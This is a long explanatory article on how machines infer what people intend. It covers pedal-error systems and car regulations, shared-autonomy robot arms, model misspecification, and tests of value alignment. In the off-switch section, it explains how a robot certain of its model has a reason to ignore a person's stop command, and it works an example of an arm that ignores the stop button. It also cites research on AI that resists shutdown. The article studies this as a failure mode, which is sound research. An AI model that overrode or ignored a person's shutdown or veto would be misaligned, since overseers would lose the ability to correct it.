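Smith and colleagues used crash recorders because earlier studies had searched written accounts of crashes for keywords. *Methodology for the Identification of Pedal Misapplication using Event Data Recorders* reports that those studies put pedal errors at about 0.2% of crashes. That figure is probably too low, because a driver who never realised the mistake can't have reported it.

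A recorder stores the pedal position in the last seconds before a crash. Smith and colleagues used these records to look for drivers who pressed the accelerator hard when they would have been expected to brake. They found signs of pedal error in 4.6% of crashes, after weighting the data to represent a US national sample. Another abstract of the study, from 2022, gives 4.3%.

The recorder can't distinguish a mistaken press from a deliberate one either, so the researchers had to make assumptions. They noted that drivers often have good reason to accelerate hard from a full stop or at a junction, and counted none of those crashes as pedal errors. This avoids many false positives but leaves out the standing start, which Regulation 175 was written for. The estimate is therefore little help in judging how many crashes the regulation could prevent.

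Both figures are shares of crashes, whereas a car has to classify every press of the pedal, and nearly all presses are deliberate. Suppose that one hard press in 100,000 is a mistake, and that a detector using only the pedal catches 90% of mistakes and wrongly flags 1% of deliberate presses. If the car blocked every flagged press, then out of 100,000 hard presses it would block about 1,000 deliberate ones and, on average, 0.9 mistaken ones. Predicting lane changes involves the same base-rate problem in a less extreme form.

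Knowing more about the driver, such as their age, wouldn't solve this problem. UN News reports that older drivers in Japan are eight times as likely as others to press the wrong pedal. If a car raised its estimate of the chance of a mistake eightfold for them, it would still block about 140 deliberate presses for each mistaken one.

Requiring a nearby obstacle helps far more. Suppose half of all mistakes happen with something a metre or so in front of the car, but only one deliberate hard press in 10,000 does. Out of 100,000 presses, the same detector would rightly block 0.45 mistakes and wrongly block 0.1 deliberate presses, so about 82% of its interventions would be right. These rates are invented, but they show why designers choose narrow triggers, even though the detector now misses the half of mistakes that happen with no obstacle nearby.

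The obstacle also makes a wrong intervention less harmful. A driver who really did want to accelerate towards a wall a metre ahead loses very little by being held back for a few seconds, whereas on an open road the same intervention could leave the car stranded in front of a lorry.

The pedal threshold also excludes some mistakes. Just over a quarter of the drivers in Smith and colleagues' pedal-error crashes pressed the accelerator to 99% or more, so a trigger set at that level would have missed most of the crashes. ISO's 90% threshold would catch more. More than one in eight drivers pressed both pedals at once during the recording, which might be a useful extra sign of a pedal error.

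Designers would set these thresholds better with more data on ordinary pedal presses. *Research on Pedal Operation Characteristics for Detecting Pedal Misapplication* uses a driving simulator to compare how fast and how forcefully drivers normally press each pedal. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Korea's vehicle-testing institute is collecting similar data from older drivers but won't have results in 2026.

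### Fourteen real crashes

Transport Canada compared the regulation with recorder data from 14 real pedal-error crashes. The summary of its *ACPE* (2026), dated July, reports that the current criteria would not have required the system to intervene in any of them. But Canada had also described the crashes to GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, after a meeting in November 2025, and the official record stated that "only a few cases would trigger" the system.

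The analysis may have changed in the months between, or the record may have counted crashes in which a car could have intervened but wasn't required to. In either case, the rule covers few of these crashes. But the sample has only 14 crashes, so even if the rule covers none of them, it could still cover up to about 19% of all crashes of this kind. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because a crash in which a driver bumps a wall at 10 km/h is less likely to be investigated than one in which a driver goes through a shop window.

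Other evidence also suggests that many pedal errors happen outside the regulation's limits. TRL's *Pedal Misapplication Study*, a British review, found that they occur throughout driving, not only when people set off or park. The Japanese transport ministry's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置［走行中］シナリオの試験・評価方法の策定について* reports that pedal-error crashes in moving cars happen at low to high speeds and seem to be costly to society. The ministry plans to include pedal errors in moving cars in its safety ratings in fiscal 2027 at the earliest.

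Canada doesn't apply Regulation 175 but is helping to draft a related global regulation, and is researching whether the trigger can be wider. Transport Canada has tested a Tesla, a Subaru and a Toyota with the UN procedure and in re-creations of six of the real crashes. It also proposed studying obstacles more than 1.5 metres away, different pedal rates and how walls appear to radar, and testing for false positives. The false-positive tests matter most for a wider trigger, because a driver five metres from an obstacle may well be accelerating hard on purpose, for example to pull out around a parked van.

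Carmakers already sell systems of this kind, but by May 2026 none had certified a car under the regulation, according to UNECE's *Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (GTR)* (2026). These systems use different sensors and work at different speeds, so some may intervene in crashes that the rule does not cover. Japan will require the system in new domestic models from September 2028, and South Korea plans to require it in passenger cars from January 2029, Asia Business Daily's *Mandatory Pedal Misoperation Prevention Devices for New Cars Starting in 2029* reported.

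### When the driver's input has to be deliberate

Under Regulation 175, the car follows the driver's input unless there is good evidence that it was a mistake. UN Regulation 157 sets the opposite default for *automated lane keeping systems*, which drive the car on motorways at SAE Level 3. While such a system is on, the car follows its own plan, and the driver's steering overrides that plan only if there is good evidence that it was intentional.

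A driver who is reading or watching a film may knock the wheel with a knee or grab it while reaching for a drink. The regulation therefore requires steering input to pass a threshold of force and duration before it overrides the system. The threshold also has to depend on whether the driver is attentive, so a firm pull from someone watching the road can override the system when the same pull from someone looking at a phone would not.

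Switching the system off must be deliberate as well. The regulation suggests a long press, a double press or two inputs at the same time, and the car has to make sure the driver is controlling the steering at that moment. Otherwise a driver could turn off the automation by accident and leave nobody steering.

The pedals have different rules. If the driver brakes harder than the system, the driver's braking takes precedence. Pressing the accelerator may override the system's speed control, but it must not make the car break the regulation's other requirements, such as keeping a safe distance. The difference makes sense because unintended braking is usually less dangerous than unintended acceleration.

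Regulation 157 also has an exception, similar to Regulation 175, that allows the system to weaken or ignore the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. A driver who wakes suddenly and wrenches the wheel towards a lorry may pass every threshold of force and duration, but almost certainly doesn't intend to hit the lorry.

The two rules differ mainly in who was driving before the input. A driver who has been steering and braking for ten minutes is probably paying attention, so most of their inputs are deliberate. Someone who handed over the driving ten minutes ago has had no reason to touch the wheel, so accidental knocks make up a larger share of their inputs.

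### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) studies a general version of this choice. A robot is considering an action with value U to a person, where U is negative if the action would do harm. The robot doesn't know U and has only a belief about it. It can act immediately, switch itself off (worth zero), or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

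A person who always chooses correctly allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Letting the person decide is therefore worth

E[max(U, 0)]

where E means the average over the robot's belief. This is never less than the value of acting immediately, E[U], or of switching off. A robot that wants to serve the person and is unsure what they want therefore has a reason of its own to leave the off switch alone. If the person reaches for the switch, the robot learns that the action was probably a bad idea.

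Real people make mistakes, which weakens the argument. In the cup-and-plate example, reaching for the right object saves 4 seconds and reaching for the wrong one costs 12. Suppose the arm can first show which object it has chosen and let the user stop it, at no cost in time, but the user makes the wrong choice in a share e of cases, whether by stopping a correct movement or by allowing a wrong one. If p is the probability that the arm has chosen correctly, letting the user decide saves on average

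4 × p × (1 − e) − 12 × (1 − p) × e

seconds, compared with 16p − 12 for acting immediately.

| Probability that the arm is right | Saving if it acts immediately | Saving if the user decides and is never wrong | Letting the user decide is better if the user is wrong less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 0.3 s | 3.1 s | 47% of the time |
| 88% | 2.1 s | 3.5 s | 29% of the time |
| 98% | 3.7 s | 3.9 s | 6% of the time |

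The more certain the arm is, the more reliable the user has to be for their veto to be useful. An arm that was completely certain would gain nothing from the user's decision and would lose time whenever the user made a mistake, giving it a reason to ignore them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should keep a robot uncertain about what people want. But a robot that is too uncertain isn't much use, since it leaves nearly everything to the person.

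By the same reasoning, how much a car should doubt a press of the accelerator depends on how often drivers press it by mistake in the circumstances the car can detect. On an open road, perhaps one hard press in 100,000 is a mistake, so the press is far better evidence of what the driver wants than anything the car could infer. When the car is a metre from a wall, most hard presses may be mistakes, so the press is nearly worthless as evidence of the driver's goal, which is presumably to park without hitting anything.

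### Obeying orders or serving the goal

The off-switch game involves a single decision, whereas *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a series of orders from the same person. It compares a robot that carries out every order literally with one that models the person as noisily rational, treats the orders as evidence of their preferences, and does what it infers they would like best. If the person never makes mistakes, obedience is the best policy. If the person sometimes does and the robot's model is right, the second robot can do better because it can use the earlier orders to recognise a bad one.

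Suppose a user always wants the cup but presses the right button 80% of the time. A robot arm that obeys each press fetches the cup 80% of the time. An arm that follows the majority of the last five presses fetches it 94% of the time, and this approaches 100% as the arm counts more presses.

This advantage depends on the user always wanting the same thing. Suppose the user wants the cup 70% of the time and the plate the other 30%, depending on whether they are thirsty, and the arm has no information about thirst. The obedient arm is still right 80% of the time. The other arm gets mostly orders for the cup, treats the orders for the plate as slips and eventually always fetches the cup, so it is right only 70% of the time. It also becomes more confident that the user always wants the cup as the orders accumulate.

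In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that when a robot's model left out something the person cared about, a robot that inferred preferences could do worse than one that simply obeyed. Including features the person didn't care about was less harmful, since the robot could learn to ignore them.

An error in β can have a similar effect. In the earlier example, the user with a tremor pushes left twice, and the arm calculates a 98% probability for the cup when the true figure is 77%. Suppose this user also makes the wrong choice about stopping the arm 20% of the time. At 98%, the arm should obey the stop button only if the user is wrong less than 6% of the time, so it would calculate that ignoring the button saves an average of 0.6 seconds per reach. The user would actually lose an average of 1.6 seconds.

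Stopping the arm is also the user's main way to show it that its model is wrong, but an arm with an overconfident model treats the stop as another unintended input. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2018) made this objection to the off-switch result. He gave examples in which a robot with a mistaken model of the person's preferences had no incentive to follow a shutdown instruction, and argued for shutdown mechanisms that don't depend on the model being right.

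Milli and colleagues recommend a compromise in which robots sometimes depart from orders but err on the side of obedience. A robot arm that meets the same user every day could start by following every order, and depart from some only after its model had predicted that user's choices well for a while. It would also need a way to detect when the model no longer fit the user. A pedal-error system can't learn this way, because most drivers will never make the mistake in that car. Its designers have to decide before the car is sold which presses the system will treat as mistakes. They can limit the harm from a wrong model by choosing situations where holding the car back would barely inconvenience the driver.

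## Noticing that the person wants something the system has not considered

The robot arm in the cup-and-plate example can assign a high probability to the wrong object even when its arithmetic is right. Suppose the user wants a napkin that lies on the left, beyond the cup, but the arm's list contains only the cup and the plate. The user pushes left twice. With β = 1, the arm again gives the cup a probability of 98%. The napkin would explain the two pushes just as well, but it gets no probability because it isn't on the list.

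Many methods assume that their list of the person's possible goals is complete. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019), for example, defines the problem so that the true goal is always among the candidates. Systems that generate new candidates during the task should miss fewer goals, but they can still miss an unusual one.

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, tested how users are affected when their goal is missing from the system's list. Eighteen people steered a real robot arm towards an object that stood behind two others. One form of assistance listed only the two front objects as possible goals and could take up to 80% of the control. The arm kept switching between these two wrong objects, and one user said, "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" People did significantly better with no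 help. They rated their frustration at 5.3 out of 7 with this assistance and 1.6 without it, and nobody preferred the assisted version. When the arm used its own camera to find all the objects, frustration was 2.1.

The researchers designed this task to be easy by hand and hard for the assistance, so it shows how much harm a missing goal can do, but not how often it does harm. Outdated object positions did much less harm. In another task, the objects moved after the arm had received their positions, and people were still faster with the assistance than without it.

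### Adding "none of these" to the list

A designer can add a "none of these" entry to the list of goals. Suppose it starts with a probability of 10%, which leaves 45% each for the cup and the plate. Nobody can predict how a person with an unknown goal would push, so for that entry the model assigns equal probability to left, straight and right.

| Pushes so far | Cup | Plate | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|
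| No pushes | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Two left | 93% | 2% | 5% |
| Four, alternating left and right | 36% | 36% | 28% |
| Six, alternating left and right | 29% | 29% | 42% |
| Two left, then three more left after passing the cup | 26% | Under 1% | 74% |

After two left pushes on the joystick, the arm assigns a lower probability to "none of these", the possibility that the user wants something it has not considered, than it did before the first push. A left push has a probability of 67% if the user wants the cup but only 33% under "none of these", so each one makes the cup more likely relative to "none of these". Alternating left and right pushes fit neither object, and eight of them raise the probability of "none of these" above 50%.

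This check therefore catches erratic evidence, but it misses an unlisted goal when the person's input also fits a listed one. Evidence that the person wants the napkin starts to appear only after the gripper has passed the cup, when another push to the left leads away from both listed objects. By then the arm may already be pulling back towards the cup.

Raising the starting probability of "none of these" doesn't solve the problem. If it started at 50%, the arm would need three left pushes instead of one to reach the 75% threshold for helping. That would delay help for everyone who wants the cup, and the arm would still reach for the cup when the user wanted the napkin.

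Fu and colleagues' arm stops helping when the user pushes away from every listed goal, so it would not react until the user first pushed past the cup. To limit the harm from a wrong guess, the arm helps only when one goal has a probability above 80%, and it then controls only a tenth of the movement, so the user can always override it.

### Situational confidence

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot estimate β, which measures how closely the person's behaviour follows what they want, together with what the person wants, instead of adding an entry to its list of explanations. They call the estimate of β *situational confidence*. If the person's behaviour looks almost random under every explanation the robot has, even the best-fitting β is low, which suggests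 that the right explanation is missing.

In the cup-and-plate example, alternating pushes fit both objects best at β = 0, because on average they do only as well as random pushing. Two left pushes fit the cup best at the highest β the designer allows, so situational confidence would also miss the napkin.

In tests by Bobu and colleagues, 12 people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee past a laptop. The robot's model included distance from the laptop but not distance from the person. When people kept the coffee away from the laptop, the robot had high confidence in the right explanation for 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept it away from their own bodies, the robot had low confidence in every explanation, as it should have. But from a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded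 that people were protecting the laptop.

Other people's paths from that position went close to the laptop, and combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence. Varied evidence can reveal a missing goal when a single demonstration does not. For example, if the user reached for the napkin on several days, with the cup in a different place each time, the cup would no longer explain the movement well.

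Bobu and colleagues also studied people who push a robot to correct it while it moves. Their robot compares the force of the push with the smallest force that would have had the same effect on the features in its model. Suppose the model includes the cup's height but not its angle. Someone who twists the cup upright may also lower it a little, but pushing straight down would have lowered it with less force. The robot therefore infers that the push was probably meant to correct something else, and hardly changes its estimate of the preferred height.

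Twelve other people compared this robot with one that learned from every push. The robot that estimated its confidence ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour when the correction concerned something missing from the model, and the two robots did about equally well when the model included it.

### Returning control to the user

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, use the same idea to decide how much an arm should help. For each listed goal, the arm estimates

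β = (t × k) / (2 × (λ + extra cost))

where t is the number of time steps so far and k is how many numbers make up each of the robot's actions. The extra cost is how much the user's path so far adds to the cost of the best path to that goal, and λ is a constant that keeps the estimate low when there is little evidence. The user's share of control is 1/β for the most likely goal, up to a maximum of 100%. Suppose t is 20 and k is 3. If λ and the extra cost add up to 10, β is 3 and the user has a third of the control. If they add up to 60, β is 0.5 and the user has all of it.

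The researchers tested this on a path to a goal that wasn't on the system's list. The ordinary belief in one of the wrong goals quickly rose to 100%, so a rule based on that belief would have left the user with no control. Situational confidence stayed low for every listed goal, and using it instead would have kept the user in full control.

Eleven people then used a keyboard to steer a simulated arm to a listed target, to an unlisted one, and to an unlisted place where they had to pour from a cup. With the listed target, situational confidence worked about as well as Dragan and Srinivasa's blending, and better than no help. On the two unlisted tasks, users made significantly smaller errors and pressed fewer keys with situational confidence than with blending, and did about as well as with no help. Blending produced the most efficient movement in the pouring task, apparently because it moved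 the arm smoothly to the wrong place.

Returning control keeps the arm from getting in the way, but it doesn't make the task easier. Each participant therefore demonstrated the two unlisted tasks five times, and the robot added them to its list. After that, participants needed fewer keypresses than without help, and they rated the assistance on those tasks as useful, which they had not done before.

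### When the model of the person is wrong

Low confidence doesn't always mean that a goal is missing from the system's list. Zurek and colleagues point out that an extremely erratic user with a listed goal can look like someone with a new one. This is a serious drawback for an assistive arm, because it would give the least help to users with severe tremors, who may need it most. Fatigue could have a similar effect, since an arm fitted to someone's steady pushes in the morning might classify their tired pushes in the evening as a sign of an unknown goal.

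A user's controls can also distort the evidence of what they want. According to *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (2020), people with more severe impairments have fewer interfaces to choose from, such as switches around the head or a tube they sip and puff through. These give only a few commands at a time, so the user has to keep switching modes. A user who wants something ahead and slightly to the left might have to push left first, then change modes to move forward. If the robot arm's model assumes that every direction is always available, it will treat those first pushes as stronger evidence that the user wants something on the left than they are.

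*Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (2020) models slips in operating the interface separately from the person's goal. The software estimates which command the person meant to give, and replaces the command it received only if the two differ and the estimate is fairly certain.

Habits also mislead goal-inference systems. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) cites extensive evidence that people often repeat what has worked before without planning it. Suppose a driver means to go to the shops on a Saturday but takes the usual turn towards work. The driving is efficient and doesn't look erratic, so nothing in it lowers the system's confidence that work is the goal.

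People may also look only a few steps ahead. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a simulated person goes for a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away to consider. A robot that assumes the person is noisily rational concludes that the two rewards are worth nearly the same. In the paper's simulations, assuming that everyone was noisily rational harmed inference much more than the irrational behaviour itself did. With the right model, some kinds of irrationality made the person's preferences easier to infer.

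### How far a modelling error carries over

No model of a person will be exactly right, so designers need to know how much small errors in the model affect what the system infers. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that in the worst case, for tasks with continuous actions such as steering, a model can be almost right about the person in every situation and still lead to a very wrong conclusion about what they want. But the proof relies on a contrived person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the robot observes.

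The second answer is more encouraging:

average squared error in the inferred preferences ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

The divergence measures how much the model's probabilities for each action differ from the person's real ones, and c is larger when different preferences lead to more clearly different behaviour. Halving the divergence halves the maximum average error. This holds only if people's choices respond to their preferences in a regular way. For instance, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla after coming to like chocolate even more. This condition fails in a simple navigation problem.

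They also collected data from ten people playing a game where they had to land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers made their model more like these players, its estimate of where the players were trying to land steadily improved. But the model only had to infer the pad's position, which is much simpler than working out what someone wants in a kitchen.

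Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are less optimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues assume only one set of preferences fits the data best, which is rarely true, and measure error in a way that can rate opposite preferences as close. Using a different measure, which runs from 0 to 1, they prove that even a tiny mistake about how much a person discounts future rewards, or about how the person's actions affect the world, can produce an error of 0.5 or more.

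A wrong β, by contrast, doesn't change which outcomes the robot thinks the person prefers. This result from Skalse and Abate assumes that the robot has complete information about the person's behaviour. After only two pushes, an arm with a wrong β still favours the right object but can be far too confident and act too soon, as in the example of the user with a tremor. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also found that the noisily rational model tolerates many kinds of error, whereas a model of perfectly rational people tolerates none.

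A short list of goals protects the arm from the worst of these results. If the true β is 0.9 and the arm uses 1, it assigns the cup a probability of 98.2% after two left pushes when it should assign 97.3%, a difference that hardly matters. Skalse and Abate likewise suggest that limiting the possible preferences might avoid some of their negative results, provided the true ones are still included. A shorter list therefore makes the arm less sensitive to errors in its model of the user, but is more likely to leave out the napkin.

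### What behaviour alone can't show

Even with unlimited observation, a robot can't determine what a person wants without assuming something about how they act. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out that behaviour depends on both a person's goals and how they pursue them, and that a robot can observe neither directly. Someone who wants the cup and has a β of 1 pushes left 67% of the time, and so does someone who wants the plate and has a β of −1, meaning that they usually push the wrong way. A robot can't distinguish these two users however many pushes it observes.

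Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't help identify what the person wants. Reversing both the person's goals and their competence adds almost nothing to the length of the description. The simplest explanations include that the person wants nothing and acts by rote, or that every action they take is exactly what they wanted to do. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account of human biases would probably take much longer to describe.

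They don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge each other's goals and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. A modest assumption can be enough. If the arm assumes that users push towards what they want more often than away from it, it can rule out the second user in the example. But designers can't always learn such assumptions from behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) describes an attempt to learn people's biases from their behaviour in similar tasks, and according to Hong and colleagues it concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

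Even if the arm assumes that users push towards what they want, it can't tell that this user wants the napkin, because two left pushes are a sensible way to reach either the napkin or the cup. Skalse and Abate suggest combining observed behaviour with other sources of data, and speech is an obvious one. Speech is also behaviour, so the arm would have to assume that people usually mean what they say. But by saying "napkin", a user can name a goal that isn't on the list, which they can't do with two pushes on a joystick.

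## Testing whether inferred intent matches what people wanted

When a user says "napkin", a tester can compare that with the intent the arm inferred. Most reaches happen without such a statement, so testers need a substitute for the person's real intent, and each substitute misses something.

| Substitute | How the tester gets it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned goal | Tells the person what to fetch | Hesitation, changes of mind and goals the tester didn't think of |
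| Report before the act | Asks what the person is about to do | Later changes of mind, which stating a goal may also discourage |
| Report after the act | Asks what the person wanted | Forgotten wishes, and wishes revised to fit what happened |
| Later behaviour | Records what the person did or accepted | Abandoned goals, and mistakes the person didn't bother to correct |
| Outside annotators | Asks other people to judge a recording | Reasons that don't show in the recording |
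| Language model as judge | Has a model compare the guess with a reference answer | Mistakes that the judge and the reference share |

Assigning people a goal leaves the least doubt about what intent a system should infer. Dragan and Srinivasa did this, as did Kenny and colleagues, who gave their operator a list of items to move.

*Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), a dissertation on mobile robots, checks how closely a robot's path matches one that a person demonstrated. But a matching path doesn't show that the robot inferred the right goal, because someone who went around a lawn may have been protecting the grass or staying in the shade.

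Language models make answers easier to score, but the same model may also have produced the labels used for scoring. Luo and colleagues used GPT-4o both to extract each passenger's state and to judge whether the system's free-text answers meant the same as those extracts. They used different prompts for the two tasks, but if GPT-4o tends to misread a certain kind of remark, the error could affect both. They describe their results as agreement with proxy labels, not as evidence that the system directly recovered what passengers had in mind.

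Exact matching doesn't need a judge, but it can mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording. One general-purpose model matched the reference for urgency, which had three permitted values, in only 0.83% of cases. Random guessing would have matched about a third of the time, so the model was probably describing urgency in words that the scoring didn't accept.

A tester can also show people two attempts and ask which is better, without asking what the goal was. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robots, describes RoboArena, which ranks robot controllers from double-blind comparisons like this. The ranking shows which controller people prefer, but both controllers may have failed to do what people wanted. Other methods in the survey use software to predict or simulate people's choices, so they measure a substitute for those choices, which are already a substitute for what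 people wanted.

### From recordings to real users

A tester can start with recordings, before the arm helps anyone, and move on to riskier tests only if the results are good:

1. Accuracy. How often is the most likely goal the right one, for people and scenes that the designers didn't use to build the system? A simple rule, such as always choosing the nearest object, gives a baseline.
2. Calibration. When the arm reports 80%, is it right about 80% of the time?
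3. Time until the right goal leads. The tester records when the right goal takes the lead for good, and how much of the task is left by then. Trials in which it never leads have to count as failures, because leaving them out would make the average look faster.
4. Harm from wrong help. Real mistakes may be too rare to measure, so the tester can make the arm help towards the wrong object in some trials, under safe conditions, and compare the time and effort with unassisted control. This would supply the 12-second cost in the cup-and-plate example.
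5. Recovery. After the user pushes back, how long does the arm take to stop helping with the wrong goal and start helping with the right one?
6. Outcomes with real users. Do the people for whom the designers built the arm get more done, with less effort, and choose to keep using it?

Good results early in the sequence don't guarantee good results later. An accurate robot arm can still be slow to give up a wrong goal. Farhadi and colleagues trained their assistance on simulated human inputs, so their cursor-steering trial with 12 participants was an important check that it also worked with real people.

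### A calibration check

Suppose a tester records 400 reaches and groups them by the probability the robot arm assigned to the goal it ranked most likely, just before it began to help. All numbers here are invented.

| Stated probability | Reaches | Arm was right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 62 | 62% |
| 80% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 95% | 200 | 164 | 82% |

The arm is well calibrated at 60% and overconfident above that. The average gap between stated and observed probability, weighted by the number of reaches, is 9.5 percentage points.

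With the time savings and losses used earlier, help saves 16p − 12 seconds on average. At a stated 80%, the predicted saving is 0.8 seconds, but the arm is right only 70% of the time, so its help loses 0.8 seconds on average. At a stated 95%, help saves 1.1 seconds instead of the predicted 3.2. The designer could use this table to correct the stated probabilities, for instance by treating 95% as 82%, and then check the correction on new reaches.

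A system can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated for particular people. Suppose a robot arm reports 80% confidence in its inferences, and is right 95% of the time for users with steady hands but 65% of the time for users with tremors. It will look perfectly calibrated in a test with equal numbers of each. Testers should therefore check calibration separately for each group, and for each regular user if there is enough data.

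Calibration isn't enough by itself either. If people want the cup and the plate equally often, a robot arm that always assigns each a 50% probability is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help predict which one a person wants.

### How many trials are enough

The 85.42% accuracy that Luo and colleagues report for driving objectives is equivalent to 205 right answers out of 240. If the cases were independent, an approximate 95% confidence interval would be

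p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n) = 0.854 ± 0.045

where p is the share right and n is the number of cases. The result supports a true accuracy of roughly 81% to 90% on cases of the same kind.

The uncertainty is probably larger, because one participant could contribute several cases, and a system that gets a person's intent wrong once may well do so again. If the 240 cases contained only as much information as 100 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 78% to 92%. The reported accuracy is also an average over three training runs, so 205 is the number of correct cases equivalent to that average, not a single model's score.

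Rare mistakes need a different calculation. Suppose an arm takes no wrong action in 300 independent trials. If its true error rate were r, the chance of such a clean run would be

(1 − r)^300

which is about 5% when r is 1%. At 95% confidence, the test therefore supports only an error rate below about 1%. A handy approximation for a clean run is 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a mistake. A single mistake in the 300 trials would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

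The trials also have to be independent. If ten people do 30 reaches each, the tester has 300 reaches but only ten users. Suppose the arm fails only for people who hold the joystick in a certain way. Ten users without a failure would show only that fewer than about 26% of users have this problem.

### Testing the robot's objective

Trials like these test what a robot does in particular situations. Another approach tests the robot's objective, the rule by which it scores outcomes. In *value alignment verification*, the tester looks for a small set of questions that shows whether the robot's objective agrees with a person's. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a driving test that any robot could take.

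Suppose a robot arm can take three paths past a full glass. The user would accept 2 extra seconds to keep the arm 1 cm farther from the glass, so this user's penalty for a path is its time in seconds plus 2 for each centimetre inside a safety margin.

| Path | Time | Distance inside the margin | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 s | 0 cm | 10 |
| B | 7 s | 1 cm | 9 |
| C | 4 s | 4 cm | 12 |

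The user wants path B. The arm adds up costs in the same way but may charge a different amount, k, for each centimetre. The tester can find out whether it will choose B with two questions:

- Is B better than A? The arm answers yes if 7 + k is less than 10, so k must be below 3.
- Is B better than C? The arm answers yes if 7 + k is less than 4 + 4k, so k must be above 1.

An arm that answers yes to both will choose B, even if its k isn't exactly 2. The tester doesn't need to know k, which is why verifying an objective can take fewer questions than learning it. Asking the arm to compare A with C would be a mistake here, because an arm with k = 1.2 would prefer C to A, unlike the user, but would still choose B.

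But if something blocked path B, that arm would choose C when the user wanted A. The two questions verify the arm's behaviour only in the situation the tester chose them for. Brown and colleagues prove that two tests can cover every environment with the same objective, but the tester must be able to build any test environment and obtain the robot's complete plan of action in it.

They also define approximate alignment. A robot passes if, from every starting point, its result is within a tolerance ε of the best possible result by the person's objective. With k = 5, for example, the arm would choose path A, which is 1 worse than B by that objective, so it would pass if ε were 1.

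### When the guarantee holds

Brown and colleagues' guarantee of exact agreement from a small set of questions applies only if the robot always chooses what its objective scores highest. That objective must be a weighted sum of features that the person's objective also uses, such as time and distance from the glass. The tester must know the person's objective and be able to obtain the robot's preferences between paths, its scores or its weights, rather than just its actions.

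If a tester knows nothing about how a robot chooses its actions, no finite number of observed actions can prove that it agrees exactly with what people wanted. A robot that picks at random between a right and a wrong action would pass a ten-question test about once in 1,000 attempts. Here Brown and colleagues suggest practical tests that offer no guarantee, such as checking what the robot does where a bad choice would be especially harmful.

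People can rarely write down their own objective, so the researchers also tried building a test from a person's choices between pairs of driving paths. When software simulated the person's choices, the best tests correctly classified every objective as aligned or not. One of these tests needed only six questions, selected from 100 choices. In a pilot, a test built from real people's choices was 72% accurate. Real people's choices may be less consistent than the software's, or may depend on things the model leaves out.

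### Later work on measuring agreement

A pass or fail gives a designer little help in improving an objective. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure the degree of agreement instead. A person ranks several outcomes, the objective ranks the same ones, and the score (if there are no ties) is

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

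which runs from −1 to 1.

In one of their examples, a car's objective gives 10 points for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A drive with a 10% chance of crashing then averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, so the objective ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The objective's ranking matches theirs on five of the six pairs and scores 0.67, but the one mismatch leads to crashes. A designer therefore needs to check which pairs are mismatched as well as the score.

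In one study, 11 people experienced in training such systems chose the better of two objectives 65% of the time without the score and 93% with it. In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners adjusted the eight weights of an objective for landing a simulated spacecraft. Software trained on the resulting objectives landed on the pad 63% of the time for the six people who had the score and 20% of the time for the five who didn't.

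Neither study tested whether the score captures what an outside user wants. The "expert" ranking in the first came from the task's scoring rule, and one of the researchers supplied the preferences in the second. The 2025 paper warns that the score can mislead designers if people's stated preferences aren't their real ones.

The score also needs enough data. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which used it for a racing game, found that the score did not reliably predict which driving would be preferred after training until the set of comparisons was large enough. The full set had 400 comparisons, but the main experiments collected at most 40.

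A robot can also estimate for itself how far it might fall short. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, have a robot decide when it has seen enough demonstrations of a task. For each objective the person might have, the robot calculates

shortfall = (best possible result − robot's result) / (best possible result − result of acting at random)

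If the best possible score is 10, and the robot would score 9 and random actions 2, the shortfall is (10 − 9)/(10 − 2), or 12.5%. The robot stops asking for demonstrations once it is, say, 95% sure that its shortfall is below a chosen limit. In a small simulated grid, five or six demonstrations were enough to bring the estimated upper limit on the shortfall close to zero.

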